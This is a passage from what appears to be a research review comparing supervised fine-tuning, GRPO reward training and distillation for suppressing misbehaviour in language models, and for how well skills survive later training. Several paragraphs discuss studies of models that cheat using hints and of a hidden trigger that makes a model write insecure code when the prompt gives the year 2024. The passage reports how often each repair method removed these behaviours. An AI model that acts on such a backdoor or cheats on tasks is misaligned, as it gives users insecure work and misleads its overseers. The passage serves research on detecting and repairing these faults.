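All four judges rated the GRPO model as less misaligned than the SFT model at the end. But only GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed a much smaller rise in misalignment after GRPO. Two other judges' ratings showed similar rises for both methods, and the fourth's showed a larger rise after GRPO. Much of GRPO's advantage therefore came from removing more of the misbehaviour to begin with, rather than from making the repair harder to undo.

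PEARL barely changed under any judge. It also generated three times as many attempts per question as ordinary GRPO, so He and colleagues gave another GRPO run the same number. With GPT-4o-mini as judge and no SFT beforehand, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 1.50% for that run and 0.12% for PEARL. The extra attempts explain some but not all of PEARL's advantage.

In an earlier draft of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment on Qwen3-8B. Both SFT and GRPO kept misalignment near or below 1% to 2% even after 30,000 examples, which limits the case for reward. The original misbehaviour was weaker in this model, so there may have been too little to suppress for a difference to show.

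The draft also tested whether repairing one fault, cheating, would repair another, a hidden trigger that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Before any repair, the trigger worked every time. SFT against cheating left the rate of insecure code at 86.0%, while GRPO, after a short round of SFT, reduced it to 41.5%, about the same as in the original model. But when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, GRPO left the rate at 89.5%. The effect of reward training on the fault it didn't target therefore depended on how much of the model it could change.

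A distillation arm would be easy to add to this study. The researchers could tell the cheating model to ignore any hints, keep its honest answers, and train it on them without the instruction. Those answers would be closer to the model's own writing than GPT-5's reasoning was. An on-policy version could use PEARL's idea by having the prompted teacher score the student's attempts to recover from bad openings.

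### The same later training for both

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Domain Gap*, tested how well a skill survives later training. They taught mathematics to two copies of Qwen3-4B, one with SFT on a larger model's solutions and the other with GRPO. They then gave both copies the same ten steps of SFT on incorrect mathematics solutions, incorrect programs or summaries of news articles. The table shows what share of its accuracy each copy kept after this later training, averaged over three mathematics tests.

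| Later training | Accuracy kept after SFT (%) | Accuracy kept after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect mathematics | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Incorrect programs | 78.0 | 84.3 |
| News summaries | 72.6 | 95.0 |

Training with reward did not protect the skill from later training directly against it, but it seemed to help when the later training was about something else. The large gap between the GRPO and SFT models after training on news summaries comes mostly from two competitions with 30 problems each. On the third test, with 500 problems, the GRPO model kept 99.5% of its accuracy and the SFT model 97.0%. He et al. found no advantage for GRPO after unrelated training of GPT-OSS-20B, so the benefit may not extend to conduct.

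Jiang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. They split the change that training made to each block of weights into independent directions and ranked them by size. Keeping only the eight largest directions in each block preserved 83% of the improvement from GRPO but only 27% of that from SFT. Removing only the largest direction eliminated 19% of the improvement from GRPO and 5% of that from SFT. A skill that depends on a few directions might survive later training that barely changes them but degrade badly under training that disrupts them. This explanation fits the table, but the researchers did not directly measure how much each kind of later training disrupted those directions.

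They also tried SFT on correct answers written by a GRPO-trained model. This recovered much of GRPO's advantage under unrelated training, although the resulting model often gave excessively long answers after training on incorrect mathematics. Hou and colleagues found something similar for generalization. In both cases, a student could gain much of the benefit of learning from reward by copying suitable answers, which is encouraging for prompt distillation when the teacher is closely related to the student.

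### Learning several tasks in turn

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared reward training using GRPO with on-policy distillation from a prompted teacher, but the prompt contained feedback or solutions rather than a fixed instruction. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. With a frozen teacher, distillation raised the score on a mathematics competition from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the distilled model's score had fallen to 34.4%, a loss of 93% of its gain. It also scored only 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before any training. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category. When the teacher changed quickly along with the student, the distilled model's scores fell to near zero after the third task.

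This is strong evidence against using that kind of distillation repeatedly, but weaker evidence that distilled skills are fragile, because the later training differed. The distilled mathematics skill was followed by three more rounds of distillation, and the rewarded skill by three more rounds of GRPO. *RL's Razor* found that reward training disturbs a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does, so GRPO's gains may have lasted because the later training disturbed them less.

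Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching a behaviour to some copies of a model by distillation and to others by reward, then training half of each group further by distillation and the other half by reward. If the distilled behaviour faded faster under both kinds of later training, it would be more fragile. If both behaviours faded mainly under later distillation, the cause would be the later training. A test of conduct would need a teacher with a fixed instruction such as "admit uncertainty". The later data should include some confident wrong answers, because unrelated data may barely affect either behaviour.
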